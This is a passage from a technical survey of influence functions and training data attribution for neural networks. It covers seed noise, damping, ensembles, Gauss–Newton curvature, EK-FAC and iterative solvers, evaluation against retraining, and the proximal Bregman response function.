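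Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran an experiment on nearly this scale. They trained a network to predict concrete strength with 500 seeds, then repeated this with each of four training examples removed in turn. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero in individual runs but approached 0.9 after averaging over hundreds of seeds. The researchers conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". The experiment suggests that retraining contains a signal, but a correlation across four examples is weak evidence, because four unrelated pairs of numbers would reach 0.9 about one time in twenty. The predictions also came from unrolling, which differentiates through the steps of training, so the result does not show that the ordinary influence formula finds the same signal.

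### Fixing the seed

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the irreducible error by fixing every random choice in training. The data weights then determine the output completely, so $\operatorname{Var}(F)=0$. They call this setting single-model attribution and use it for their method, MAGIC.

Fixing the seed also changes the question, from the average result of retraining to how one particular run would have gone. Someone investigating a deployed model's answer may care about that run, whereas someone choosing data for future models needs the average. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a perfect single-model method would also give the average, because its predictions could be averaged over many seeds. Knowing the average perfectly may be little help in predicting any one run.

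The W-shaped loss from the previous section shows the difference. The same tilt of $0.1t$ moves the hilltop from 0 to 0.101. Each run starts at a random point between the original minima, $-1$ and $1$, and rolls downhill.

For about 95% of starting points, the run ends in the same valley with and without the data. The influence estimate of $-0.05$ is close to the true shift for these runs, which is $-0.047$ or $-0.054$. The other 5% start between 0 and 0.101 and switch valleys, moving by about $-2.05$. These large moves bring the average shift over all starting points to $-0.151$, three times the estimate.

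Using the same seeds with and without the data also makes the average effect easier to measure. The variance of the difference between two runs is about 2 when their starting points are independent and 0.19 when they share a starting point, so pairing the runs gives the same precision with about a tenth as many. In a real network, the reduction depends on how similar the paired runs remain.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that training can be chaotic, so even with a fixed seed, a tiny change in the data may send a run to a distant part of the parameter space. They add that removing an example while keeping the batch size fixed changes when all later examples appear. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this second problem by leaving removed examples in their batches with zero weight. They address the first by restricting the method to training procedures whose output changes smoothly with the data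 weights, a condition that many standard procedures do not meet.

### Noise in flat directions

The influence formula divides a gradient component by the curvature $h$ in its direction, which turns a noise variance of $\sigma^2$ into $\sigma^2/h^2$. At $h=0.01$, the formula multiplies the variance by 10,000. Damping of 0.1 raises the divisor to 0.11 and lowers the multiplier to about 83.

The price is bias. In this direction the true response to a gradient component $g$ is $100g$, but the damped formula gives about $9g$, so it loses 91% of the signal. Combining both errors, the mean squared error is $10{,}000\,\sigma^2$ without damping and about

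$$8{,}264\,g^2+83\,\sigma^2$$

with it. Damping therefore helps only if the noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.91 times the size of the gradient component. Averaging 121 independent gradient estimates would reduce the noise just as much as damping does, with no loss of signal.

Noise in the curvature is harder to average away. Suppose the true curvature is 0.01 and a solver is equally likely to compute it as 0.005 or 0.015. The inverses are 200 and about 67, which average to about 133, while the correct inverse is 100. Averaging the scores from many runs of this solver would leave an error of about a third, so here the solver's noise becomes bias.

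An eigenvalue of exactly zero can be worse still, because rounding errors may turn it into a tiny positive number such as $10^{-7}$, whose inverse is ten million. Mlodozeniec and colleagues warn that such values would dominate the inverse, so they discard any eigenvalue below one ten-thousandth of the largest. This also reduces variance but adds bias if some of the discarded eigenvalues are not truly zero.

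Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, found a similar problem in a ResNet-18. They had to invert the covariance matrix of the network's features, whose largest eigenvalue was more than 100,000 times its smallest. This raised, by a factor of about 10,000, the upper limit they could prove on how much a small change in the training data would change the scores. They could not guarantee the order of any pair of influence scores using ordinary distances between data points, but they could for 68.7% of pairs using a distance that counts movement in low-variance directions as large. This second guarantee covers a different set of data changes, so it does not make the scores more accurate. These limits also describe the worst case, and typical noise may be much smaller.

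### Averaging over trained models

An ensemble for attribution usually consists of several models trained on the same data with different seeds. One computes influence scores for each model from its own gradients and curvature, then averages the scores across models. Averaging the parameters instead could produce a much worse model, since the average of the two minima in the W-shaped loss is the peak between them.

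With $K$ independently trained models, the variance of the average score is $\operatorname{Var}(P)/K$. The second model removes half of the original variance, the fifth removes another 5%, and the tenth only about 1%. To translate this into accuracy, let the noise in one model's scores have $\nu$ times the variance of the signal. If this noise is unrelated to the ground truth, the Pearson correlation with it is

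$$r_K=\frac{r_\infty}{\sqrt{1+\nu/K}},$$

where $r_\infty$ is the correlation that an unlimited ensemble would reach. If $\nu=3$, one model gets 50% of the way to $r_\infty$, two get 63%, five get 79% and ten get 88%. Bias and noise in the ground truth both keep $r_\infty$ below 1, however many models there are.

In the W-shaped example, averaging over an ensemble does not improve the estimate. The influence estimate is $-0.05$ at both minima, so the average over any number of trained models is also $-0.05$, while the average true shift is $-0.151$. The scores have no variance to remove, so the whole error is bias.

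Training several large models just to compute influence scores is expensive, so some researchers build ensembles from a single trained model. One way is to switch off random units of the network (dropout). Another is to freeze the network and train several small sets of additional parameters, known as LoRA adapters. The members of such an ensemble share most of their parameters, so their errors are correlated. With correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

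$$\operatorname{Var}(P)\Big[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big],$$

which never falls below $\rho\operatorname{Var}(P)$. At $\rho=0.5$, ten members still leave 55% of the original variance.

Even so, ensembles that take less compute to train can work well. In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024), one model with three adapters reached a similar LDS to five independently trained models with 78.4% less training time, equivalent to about 1.1 full training runs instead of five. The test used a music-generating network and TRAK, a method that averages over an ensemble by design, so the reduction may differ for ordinary influence functions.

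Averaging over other models can make attribution for a single model less accurate. If an example had an unusually large effect in that model's training run, the method should predict that effect, but averaging replaces it with the example's typical effect across runs. Averaging still lowers the variance, but it adds bias to the estimate of the effect in that run.

### Treating the trained model as a random draw

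In distributional attribution, Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat variation between training runs as part of what the method predicts instead of as an error in the prediction. The training data determine a probability distribution over trained models, and each run draws one model from it. The method aims to predict how removing a training example changes this distribution.

An influence function can be used to predict the distribution of models trained without a given example. The first step is to train a model on all the data and shift its parameters by the estimated effect of removing the example. If the approximation holds, the shifted model behaves like a draw from that distribution. Repeating this with many seeds estimates the whole distribution.

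Mlodozeniec and colleagues give two arguments for this procedure. The first is the result from the previous section that the sensitivity of a long training run approaches the pseudo-inverse formula, except along flat directions. The second is that, on the concrete data, the correlation between the predictions from unrolling and those from influence functions reached about 0.9 late in training.

The other argument models the trained parameters as a draw from a distribution proportional to $e^{-\beta R(\theta)}$, where $R$ is the training loss, as was done earlier for the W-shaped loss. Changing the weight of an example changes this distribution, and a smooth rule for shifting the parameters by a small amount can bring the old distribution closer to the new one. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. In the limit of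 large $\beta$, the rules that bring the two distributions closest are those that agree with the influence function at the lowest points of the loss.

This result does not require a convex loss, but it assumes that the removed example has the same loss at all the lowest points. That assumption is reasonable if all those solutions fit the example perfectly. It fails for the W-shaped loss, where the tilt adds 0.1 at one minimum and subtracts 0.1 at the other. The theorem therefore justifies influence functions for networks with many equivalent solutions, but it does not cover the jumps that caused most of the error in the W-shaped case.

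Looking at the whole distribution can change which examples seem important. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, whereas removing its neighbour shifted it only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ranked random subsets of the concrete data by their effect on the average and on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their members, and 11% on MNIST.

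Influence functions did not predict these changes in variance well, and of the methods tested, only exact unrolling captured them. If an influence function shifts every trained model by about the same amount, the predicted distribution moves without becoming wider or narrower. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, estimate the effect on uncertainty directly. They score a subset by how much removing it would raise the uncertainty of a linearised network's prediction. They convert classification into regression first, and the score does not depend on the labels, so it does not measure whether a change in the prediction is an improvement.

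There is some evidence that the distributional approach is useful in practice. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence scores to choose 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to remove, then retrained a vision transformer on the rest. Choosing the images by their average score over ten models improved test accuracy more, on average, than choosing them for each seed by that seed's own scores. They take this as a sign that influence functions predict changes in the distribution better than changes in a single run. However, an average of ten scores is also less noisy than a single score, which could explain the gain under either interpretation. Distributional attribution changes the target, while averaging lowers the variance but does not remove the bias of each estimate.

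### Sampling around one trained model

The local Bayesian influence function, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues introduce in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, also uses a distribution over parameters, but it needs only one trained model. The distribution covers the neighbourhood of the trained parameters $\hat\theta$:

$$p_\gamma(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{n}L(z_k,\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2\Big).$$

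The constant $\gamma$ controls how strongly the second term holds the samples near $\hat\theta$. The influence of a training example on a test example is

$$\text{BIF}_\gamma(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\operatorname{Cov}_\gamma\big(L(z,\theta),\,L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)\big).$$

The covariance comes from differentiating the average test loss with respect to the weight of $z$ in the exponent. When it is positive, parameters that fit the training example $z$ better also tend to fit the test example better, so giving $z$ more weight lowers the test loss.

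This formula has no inverse Hessian, but the spread of the samples contains the same information. The samples spread widely in directions with little curvature, so two losses that both change along such a direction have a large covariance. If the losses were exactly linear and the distribution Gaussian, the result would be the damped influence function. The covariance also includes effects of the losses' own curvature, which the ordinary formula omits.

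The algorithm that draws the samples is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy version of gradient descent. Starting at $\hat\theta$, it repeats the step

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big[\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k\in B}\nabla L(z_k,\theta)+\gamma(\theta-\hat\theta)\Big]+\xi,$$

where $B$ is a random batch of $m$ examples, $\eta$ is the step size, $\beta$ sets the weight of the loss, and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\eta$ in every direction. At each step the software records the losses of the training and test examples. Several independent chains of such steps provide the data for the covariance.

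Kreer and colleagues set $n\beta=200$ and $\gamma=10{,}000$ for the main retraining experiment. To leading order, this is the same as adding damping of $\gamma/(n\beta)=50$ to the Hessian of the average loss, so the damping largely determines the result in directions with curvature much less than 50. They used four chains of 100 draws each. Even if all 400 draws were independent, an estimated correlation near zero would have a standard error of 0.05, and successive draws from a chain are not independent.

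Kreer and colleagues retrained a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters on 100 random subsets of CIFAR-10 and repeated the procedure with five seeds. The new method did about as well as EK-FAC, the approximate inverse Hessian that Grosse and colleagues applied to language models. It was slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones. Both methods beat TRAK and plain gradient similarity, although TRAK ran without its usual ensemble.

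The accuracy varied substantially from seed to seed, but within each seed EK-FAC, gradient similarity and the Bayesian method gave similar results. This suggests that the variation comes from something the methods share, such as the trained model or the noisy ground truth, rather than from sampling errors. The test also has two limitations. The original model trained for eight passes over its data and the retrained models for one, so they differed in more than their data. Kreer and colleagues also define the LDS so that it ranks the test images within each subset instead of ranking the subsets for each test image. A method might therefore score well by identifying which images are generally difficult, and the results are not directly comparable with other LDS figures.

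The method did worse on a language model. On Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, it scored 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity. The score was sensitive to the sampling settings, and 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over them. On CIFAR-10, the results were stable across a wide range of settings, as long as the sampler discarded its first 100 draws and the recorded losses had settled. Kreer and colleagues attribute the poor language result to difficulties with sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap, but they have not yet shown this.

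Sampling can reduce bias by avoiding a rigid approximation of the Hessian and by including some of the loss's higher-order shape. But it adds sampling noise, and the pull towards $\hat\theta$ introduces the same kind of bias as damping. It also doesn't reduce the variance between trained models, because every sample stays near one trained model. Reducing that variance would require repeating the procedure around several trained models and averaging the scores.

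## Linearising the network's outputs to get a usable curvature matrix

Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training losses for regression and classification, are convex functions of a network's outputs. The training loss has negative curvature only because the outputs are nonlinear in the parameters. Linearising the outputs around the trained parameters therefore makes the loss convex. The Hessian of the resulting loss at those parameters is the Gauss–Newton matrix, and influence methods for large networks usually invert this matrix, or an approximation to it, instead of the true Hessian.

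### Splitting the Hessian

Let $u_i(\theta)$ be the network's outputs on training example $i$. In classification these are the logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of first derivatives of these outputs with respect to the parameters, $B_i$ the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $r_{ik}$ the slope of the loss with respect to output $k$. Applying the chain rule twice gives

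$$H=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top B_iJ_i}_{G}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k r_{ik}\,\nabla^2_\theta u_{ik}}_{Q}.$$

$G$, the Gauss–Newton matrix, combines the curvature of the loss with the first derivatives of the network's outputs. $Q$ contains the second derivatives of those outputs, each weighted by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output.

Now linearise the outputs around the trained parameters:

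$$u_i(\theta)\approx u_i(\hat\theta)+J_i(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

The right-hand side has no second derivatives, so $Q$ disappears. The outputs and their first derivatives at $\hat\theta$ stay the same, so $G$ and the gradients in the influence formula do not change. The only difference is that the formula now inverts $G$ instead of $H$.

The curvature of the linearised loss in a direction $v$ is

$$v^\top Gv=\frac1n\sum_i(J_iv)^\top B_i(J_iv).$$

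For squared error, $B_i$ is the identity matrix and each term is a sum of squares. For cross-entropy, $B_i=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities. Writing $w=J_iv$, each term becomes

$$\sum_kp_kw_k^2-\Big(\sum_kp_kw_k\Big)^2,$$

which is the variance of a quantity that equals $w_k$ with probability $p_k$. Neither expression can be negative, so $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, wherever training stopped. It can still have zero eigenvalues, and it must have some if the network has more parameters than there are outputs over the whole training set. The usual formula therefore inverts $G+\lambda I$, and any positive damping $\lambda$ is enough to make the inverse exist.

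### A network with two parameters

Consider again the tiny network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, with the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Suppose that training stops early, at $a=b=0.5$, where the output is 0.25 and the slope of the loss with respect to the output is $-0.75$. Then

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix},\quad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.75\\-0.75&0\end{pmatrix},\quad H=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.5\\-0.5&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

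The Hessian is indefinite, with eigenvalue $-0.25$ along $(1,1)$ and $0.75$ along $(1,-1)$. The Gauss–Newton matrix has eigenvalues $0.5$ and $0$ along the same two directions, respectively.

Giving the example extra weight $\varepsilon$ should increase $a$ and $b$, because the output is still too low. The gradient of its loss is $-0.375$ for each parameter. The influence formula predicts that each parameter changes by $-1.5\varepsilon$ with the Hessian, which is the wrong direction, and by $+0.75\varepsilon$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix.

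Along $(1,-1)$, however, the loss curves upwards, and $G$ has zero curvature there. $Q$ can contribute positive as well as negative curvature, so deleting it also removes accurate information.

### What the linearisation loses and what it cannot fix

Hong and colleagues describe two cases in which dropping $Q$ loses little information. In the first, the network fits every training example almost perfectly, so the slopes $r_{ik}$ are close to zero and so is $Q$. In the example, this happens at $a=b=1$, where $H$ and $G$ are equal. In the second, the network is very wide and its outputs remain almost linear in the parameters throughout training. More information should be lost if training stopped early or if there are many examples the network cannot fit.

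The full Hessian can also work well as it stands. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, estimate how predictions respond to changes in the training labels, using a formula that contains the inverse of the full Hessian. They compared their estimates with refitted models using $R^2$, which, unlike a correlation, penalises estimates of the wrong size. For networks with smooth activation functions on three datasets, $R^2$ was between 0.99 and 1.00. These experiments changed labels but removed no examples, so ordinary influence estimates could be less accurate.

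Linearising the outputs also doesn't correct estimates that fail because the minimum moves too far. The W-shaped loss used earlier is, up to a constant, $\tfrac14(t^2-1)^2$, so it can be treated as the loss of a network with output $t^2$ and target 1. Its Gauss–Newton curvature is $2t^2$, whereas the true curvature is $3t^2-1$. At $t=0.3$, linearising replaces $-0.73$ with $0.18$, which corrects the sign of the estimate. But at the minimum $t=1$ both curvatures are 2, so linearising changes no estimate made there, and the formula still fails to predict the jump to the other valley at $c=0.4$.

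### Inverting the matrix

The Gauss–Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian, so a big network still needs an indirect way to compute $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the gradient for the test example. The quadratic that conjugate gradients minimises now has a minimum, but the method works poorly when $G$ is estimated on small batches of data, because the estimates are noisy. It can also be slow when the eigenvalues of $G$ differ by many orders of magnitude. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which attributes the outputs of vision-language models, reports that on the raw Hessian the solver repeatedly met negative curvature and stopped early. Switching to the Gauss–Newton matrix fixed this, but even with substantial damping the solver's error did not fall reliably, and each solve took far more compute than the alternatives.

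The stochastic series repeats the step

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta\big[(G+\lambda I)x-v\big],$$

estimating $G$ from a fresh batch each time. It converges on average if $\eta$ is smaller than one over the largest damped eigenvalue, though it may need thousands of steps. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping after $T$ steps has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\eta T)$ to the damping. Suppose $\eta=0.1$, $\lambda=0.001$ and $T=100$, starting from zero. In a direction with curvature 1 the solver has converged. In a direction with curvature 0.001 it should multiply the gradient by 500 but multiplies it by only about 10. Someone who believes they are using a damping of 0.001 is in effect using about 0.1.

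EK-FAC avoids the iterations by replacing $G$ with a matrix that is easy to invert. It first ignores all interactions between layers, so that each layer's block can be inverted separately. In the two-parameter network, where each parameter is a layer, this keeps only the diagonal entries of $G$ and doubles the predicted change from $0.75\varepsilon$ to $1.5\varepsilon$. The diagonal of $Q$ is zero in this example, and Hong and colleagues point out that the within-layer blocks of $Q$ are also zero in any network with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. For these networks, dropping $Q$ adds no further error to a method that already ignores interactions between layers.

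A single layer's block is still too big. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has $10^{12}$ entries. But each weight's gradient is the product of the activation entering the weight and the gradient arriving from the layers above. K-FAC, the simpler method that EK-FAC builds on, assumes these two quantities are statistically independent. The block then factorises into one matrix for the activations and one for the gradients, each with a million entries.

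K-FAC's assumption that activations and gradients are independent can be badly wrong. Suppose a weight's activation and gradient are both 1 on the same half of the examples and both 0 on the other half. The curvature is the average squared product, 0.5, but K-FAC multiplies the average squared activation by the average squared gradient and gets 0.25. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which gives the correct 0.5 here. Hong and colleagues found that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues caused most of the error in both the curvature matrix and the influence scores. However, EK-FAC can't correct eigenvectors that point in the wrong directions, even with more compute.

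These averages must use labels sampled from the model's own predictions. The average outer product of the gradients then equals $G$ for both squared error and cross-entropy. Using the actual training labels gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which several attribution methods use because it is simpler to compute.

### Combining EK-FAC with an iterative solver

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called ASTRA. Its update is

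$$x\leftarrow x-\eta\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(G+\lambda I)x-v\big],$$

where $P$ is the EK-FAC matrix and $\tilde\lambda$ its damping. The bracket is zero only at the correct answer, so errors in $P$ affect how fast the solver gets there and not where it ends up. Starting from $x=0$ with $\eta=1$ and equal damping, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC estimate, and later steps correct it.

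In most of the tests, the solver converged in fewer than 200 steps with the same learning rate, 0.01. The plain series made slow progress, and its best learning rate ranged from 0.01 to 1 depending on the dataset.

Wang and colleagues tested whether more accurate inverses give better attribution by measuring the LDS on two small regression datasets, three image datasets and a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained on 100 random halves of each training set, with 50 or 100 runs per half for the smaller models and 10 for GPT-2. ASTRA scored higher than EK-FAC in almost every setting. Its LDS with one trained model was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores over several models often raised it to about 0.6.

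The largest gain came on a ResNet-9, where EK-FAC scored 0.25 and an ensemble with ASTRA scored 0.6. EK-FAC probably did so badly there because it needs additional assumptions for convolutional layers. Some of the difference may come from averaging over the ensemble rather than from the solver.

Ensembles also helped ASTRA more than they helped EK-FAC. This fits the earlier split of the error into bias and variance, since averaging helps more once a better solver has removed the bias caused by EK-FAC's assumptions. On the clothing-image dataset FashionMNIST, the more accurate inverse made a much bigger difference with an ensemble than without one.

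Wang and colleagues also tested which directions matter on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They kept only the part of the solution along eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.1, then lowered this threshold in steps to 0.00001. Keeping only the high-curvature directions made the LDS considerably worse. Flat directions amplify noise, as the previous section explained, but here they evidently carried enough signal to be worth keeping. This is evidence against discarding them or using solvers that stop before reaching them.

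### Choosing the damping

Heavier damping can nevertheless help. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed influence functions with conjugate gradients and found that raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. Their solver took only ten steps, so part of the gain may have come from heavier damping making the problem easier to solve. The best settings differed between datasets and models. Tuning $\lambda$ against the LDS would require retraining dozens of models, which influence functions are supposed to avoid.

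They therefore propose a rule that needs only the original model. Let $h_j$ be the eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher and $g_j$ the components of the test output's gradient along the matching eigenvectors. For each candidate $\lambda$, compute

$$t_k=\sum_j\frac{h_jg_j^2}{(h_j+\lambda)^k},\qquad \xi(\lambda)=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}},$$

average $\xi$ over some test examples, and choose the $\lambda$ that brings the average closest to 0.5.

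The damped inverse multiplies the gradient in direction $j$ by $1/(h_j+\lambda)$, and $\xi$ is a weighted average of these multipliers divided by their root mean square. Very heavy damping makes all the multipliers nearly equal, so $\xi$ is close to 1. With very light damping, a few flat directions can have very large multipliers, which pushes $\xi$ towards 0. At $\xi=0.5$, the multipliers have a standard deviation of about 1.7 times their mean.

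The theory behind the rule is incomplete. Wang, Deng and colleagues prove that a Pearson version of the LDS rises with $\lambda$ as long as another quantity is larger than $\xi$. That quantity depends on retrained models, so they replace it with the constant 0.5, which they chose because it worked. They report that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well.

Tests of the rule covered six settings, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a transformer that generates music. The damping it chose was generally much better than none and often close to the best value. Setting $\lambda$ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues did not work consistently. The rule also worked for TRAK, which uses a projected version of the Gauss–Newton matrix.

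Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also avoid tuning $\lambda$, but they derive it from the learning rate and the number of training steps, which gave values from 0.0009 to 0.10. Under either rule, the damped formula estimates the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's other predictions and its parameters close to where they were (the proximal Bregman response function), rather than the effect of ordinary retraining.

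### Replacing the matrix with the identity

As $\lambda$ grows, $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ approaches $I/\lambda$, and the influence score becomes proportional to the inner product of the training and test gradients, which requires no curvature matrix. In *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue for using this inner product directly. They point out that a small $\lambda$ may not make the Hessian invertible, while a large one makes the inverse look like the identity. They also argue that a training example whose gradient points in a similar direction to the validation gradient should help the model whether or not the loss is convex.

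The first argument is weaker for the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is invertible with any positive damping. The second supports using the inner product to tell helpful examples from harmful ones, though Yang and colleagues accept that the inner product may not recover the exact influence. They also warn that it can fail if the model is far from convergence, because the validation gradient is then a poor predictor of where training will end.

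In synthetic experiments, Yang and colleagues first trained a logistic regression on 150 points, 10 of them with flipped labels, and the inner products almost perfectly matched the ordinary influence scores. They then trained a small neural network on 200 points arranged in two interlocking half-moons, 20 of them mislabelled. The inner products still separated the mislabelled points from the rest, but the influence scores did not, which they attribute to errors in the inverse Hessian. The test shows that using an inaccurate inverse Hessian can be worse than leaving it out, but it doesn't check the scores against retraining, and finding flipped labels mostly requires getting the sign of each score right.

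The identity matrix does not correct for directions that affect predictions broadly. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to find data related to a particular concept, explains that the inverse Gauss–Newton matrix gives less weight to directions in which small changes would strongly alter the model's predictions on its reference data. Without this correction, a training example can score highly because it shifts predictions in general, even if it has little specific connection to the test example.

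Replacing the curvature matrix with the identity sometimes makes little difference in practice. In the Pythia-14M experiment in the previous section, gradient similarity scored only slightly lower than EK-FAC. The identity is also much easier to use with large models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) looks for the training examples behind a language model's harmful replies. It notes that the Hessian takes a lot of compute to estimate, and scores examples by the cosine between gradients at the final checkpoint.

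### Which matrix finds the right text

Sindlinger and colleagues compared three curvature matrices on GPT-2-type language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Gradient similarity uses the identity matrix, TrackStar uses an empirical Fisher that includes gradients from the test sentences, and the third method uses K-FAC. All three used compressed gradients scaled to unit length. The baseline was BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query.

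They used the full and filtered models described earlier, trained with and without sentences containing a given grammatical construction. For each of four constructions, they kept only the test pairs on which the full model preferred the grammatical sentence and the filtered model did not. An example of a pair is "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked up to five million training sentences by how much more they influenced the grammatical version than the ungrammatical one. The table gives the percentage of the top ten that contained the construction, for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

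| Construction | Test pairs | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("himself") | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Words that need a negative ("anymore") | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "There are few…" | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Questions with "which" | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC was the best of the three on every construction, 9 to 18 percentage points ahead of the identity (gradient similarity). TrackStar's results were less consistent. On questions, gradient similarity found the construction more than twice as often as TrackStar did, although Sindlinger and colleagues describe gradient similarity as the weakest method throughout. They trained with only one random seed, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

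BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, tied with the best influence method on questions and did worse on the other two. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the two sentences in a reflexive pair can differ only in the pronoun, and matching words is enough to find other sentences that contain it.

Many of the remaining top-ranked sentences were also relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "the boy". Counting such sentences as mistakes may understate how well the influence scores work.

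The same problem is worse for facts such as the capital of Poland. TrackStar did best, but at most 35% of any method's top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. In K-FAC's top ten for a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one part and 19% mentioned both. Yet removing the supporting sentences lowered the models' accuracy on facts by only three to four percentage points, so the models may have learned much of this knowledge from less direct evidence. Some of the top-ranked sentences look like errors. About 22% had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the scaling to unit length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

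Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues made almost no difference in these experiments. In a smaller test on 500,000 sentences per construction, the best average precision was 56.1% for EK-FAC and 55.9% for K-FAC, and changing the damping from 0.01 to 0.1 moved the averages by less than 1.5 points. Hong and colleagues had found the eigenvalues to be the main source of error, but they measured the LDS, which adds up the scores of a large part of the training set. Errors in the size of the scores can lower the LDS without changing which sentences rank in the top ten, and precision in the top ten depends only on that ranking.

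## How much of the gap to retraining is linearisation error

A better curvature matrix makes the tangent to the response function more accurate, but some of the disagreement with retraining may not come from using a tangent. To find out how much, Bae and colleagues started from leave-one-out retraining and changed it one step at a time until it became the influence estimate. At each step they measured how much the network's outputs changed, which splits the disagreement into five parts.

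### From retraining to the influence estimate

In the table, $\theta_0$ stands for the initial parameters and $\hat\theta$ for the trained ones, whether or not training reached a minimum. $D_i$ measures how much the model's output on training example $i$ has changed.

| Stage | What it minimises | Starts from | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | $R(\theta)-\frac1nL(z,\theta)$ | $\theta_0$ | – |
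| Warm-start retraining | the same | $\hat\theta$ | Warm-start gap |
| Proximal retraining | $R(\theta)-\frac1nL(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ | $\hat\theta$ | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | $\frac1n\sum_iD_i-\frac1nL(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ | $\hat\theta$ | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearised PBRF | the PBRF objective with tangents in place of curves | $\hat\theta$ | Linearisation error |
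| Influence estimate | the same, solved approximately | $\hat\theta$ | Solver error |

The warm-start gap is zero for a strictly convex loss, because every run ends at the same minimum. In a network, cold-start and warm-start runs can end at different minima. Cold-start retraining measures what a fresh run would have learned without the example, while warm-start retraining measures how the existing model would change.

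The proximity gap comes from damping, which pulls the parameters towards their trained values. Bae and colleagues compare this effect to stopping the retraining early, and they again attribute the gap to a change in the question being answered. That is reasonable if the goal is to describe a small update to the model, but someone who wants to predict the result of full retraining would call the gap a bias.

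The non-convergence gap arises when the original training stopped before reaching a minimum. Continuing to train without the example lowers the loss on all the other examples, and most of that improvement would have happened even if the example had been kept. Bae and colleagues call the extra training a nuisance and argue that an estimate is more useful if it ignores this effect.

The last two parts are errors in the ordinary sense. Linearisation error comes from using a linear approximation, and solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product approximately.

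### The proximal Bregman response function

The PBRF is the result of the following minimisation, where $u_i$ again stands for the network's outputs on example $i$:

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nD_i\big(u_i(\theta),u_i(\hat\theta)\big)-\frac1nL(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term replaces the training loss. Writing $\ell_i(u)$ for the loss on example $i$ as a function of the outputs, the Bregman divergence is

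$$D_i(u,\hat u)=\ell_i(u)-\ell_i(\hat u)-\nabla\ell_i(\hat u)^\top(u-\hat u),$$

the height of the loss above its tangent at the old outputs. For a loss that is convex in the outputs, this is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs have not changed. For squared error it is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions. For cross-entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities. The training labels drop out in both cases, so the first term has the same effect as training the network on its own earlier predictions.

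The second term raises the loss on the removed example, and the third is the damping term, which keeps the parameters close to their trained values. Without the second term, the trained parameters would already be optimal for this objective, even if the network were only half trained.

Getting from the PBRF to the influence formula takes three replacements. The outputs become linear in the parameters, the loss becomes quadratic in the outputs, and the loss on the removed example becomes its tangent. The objective is then

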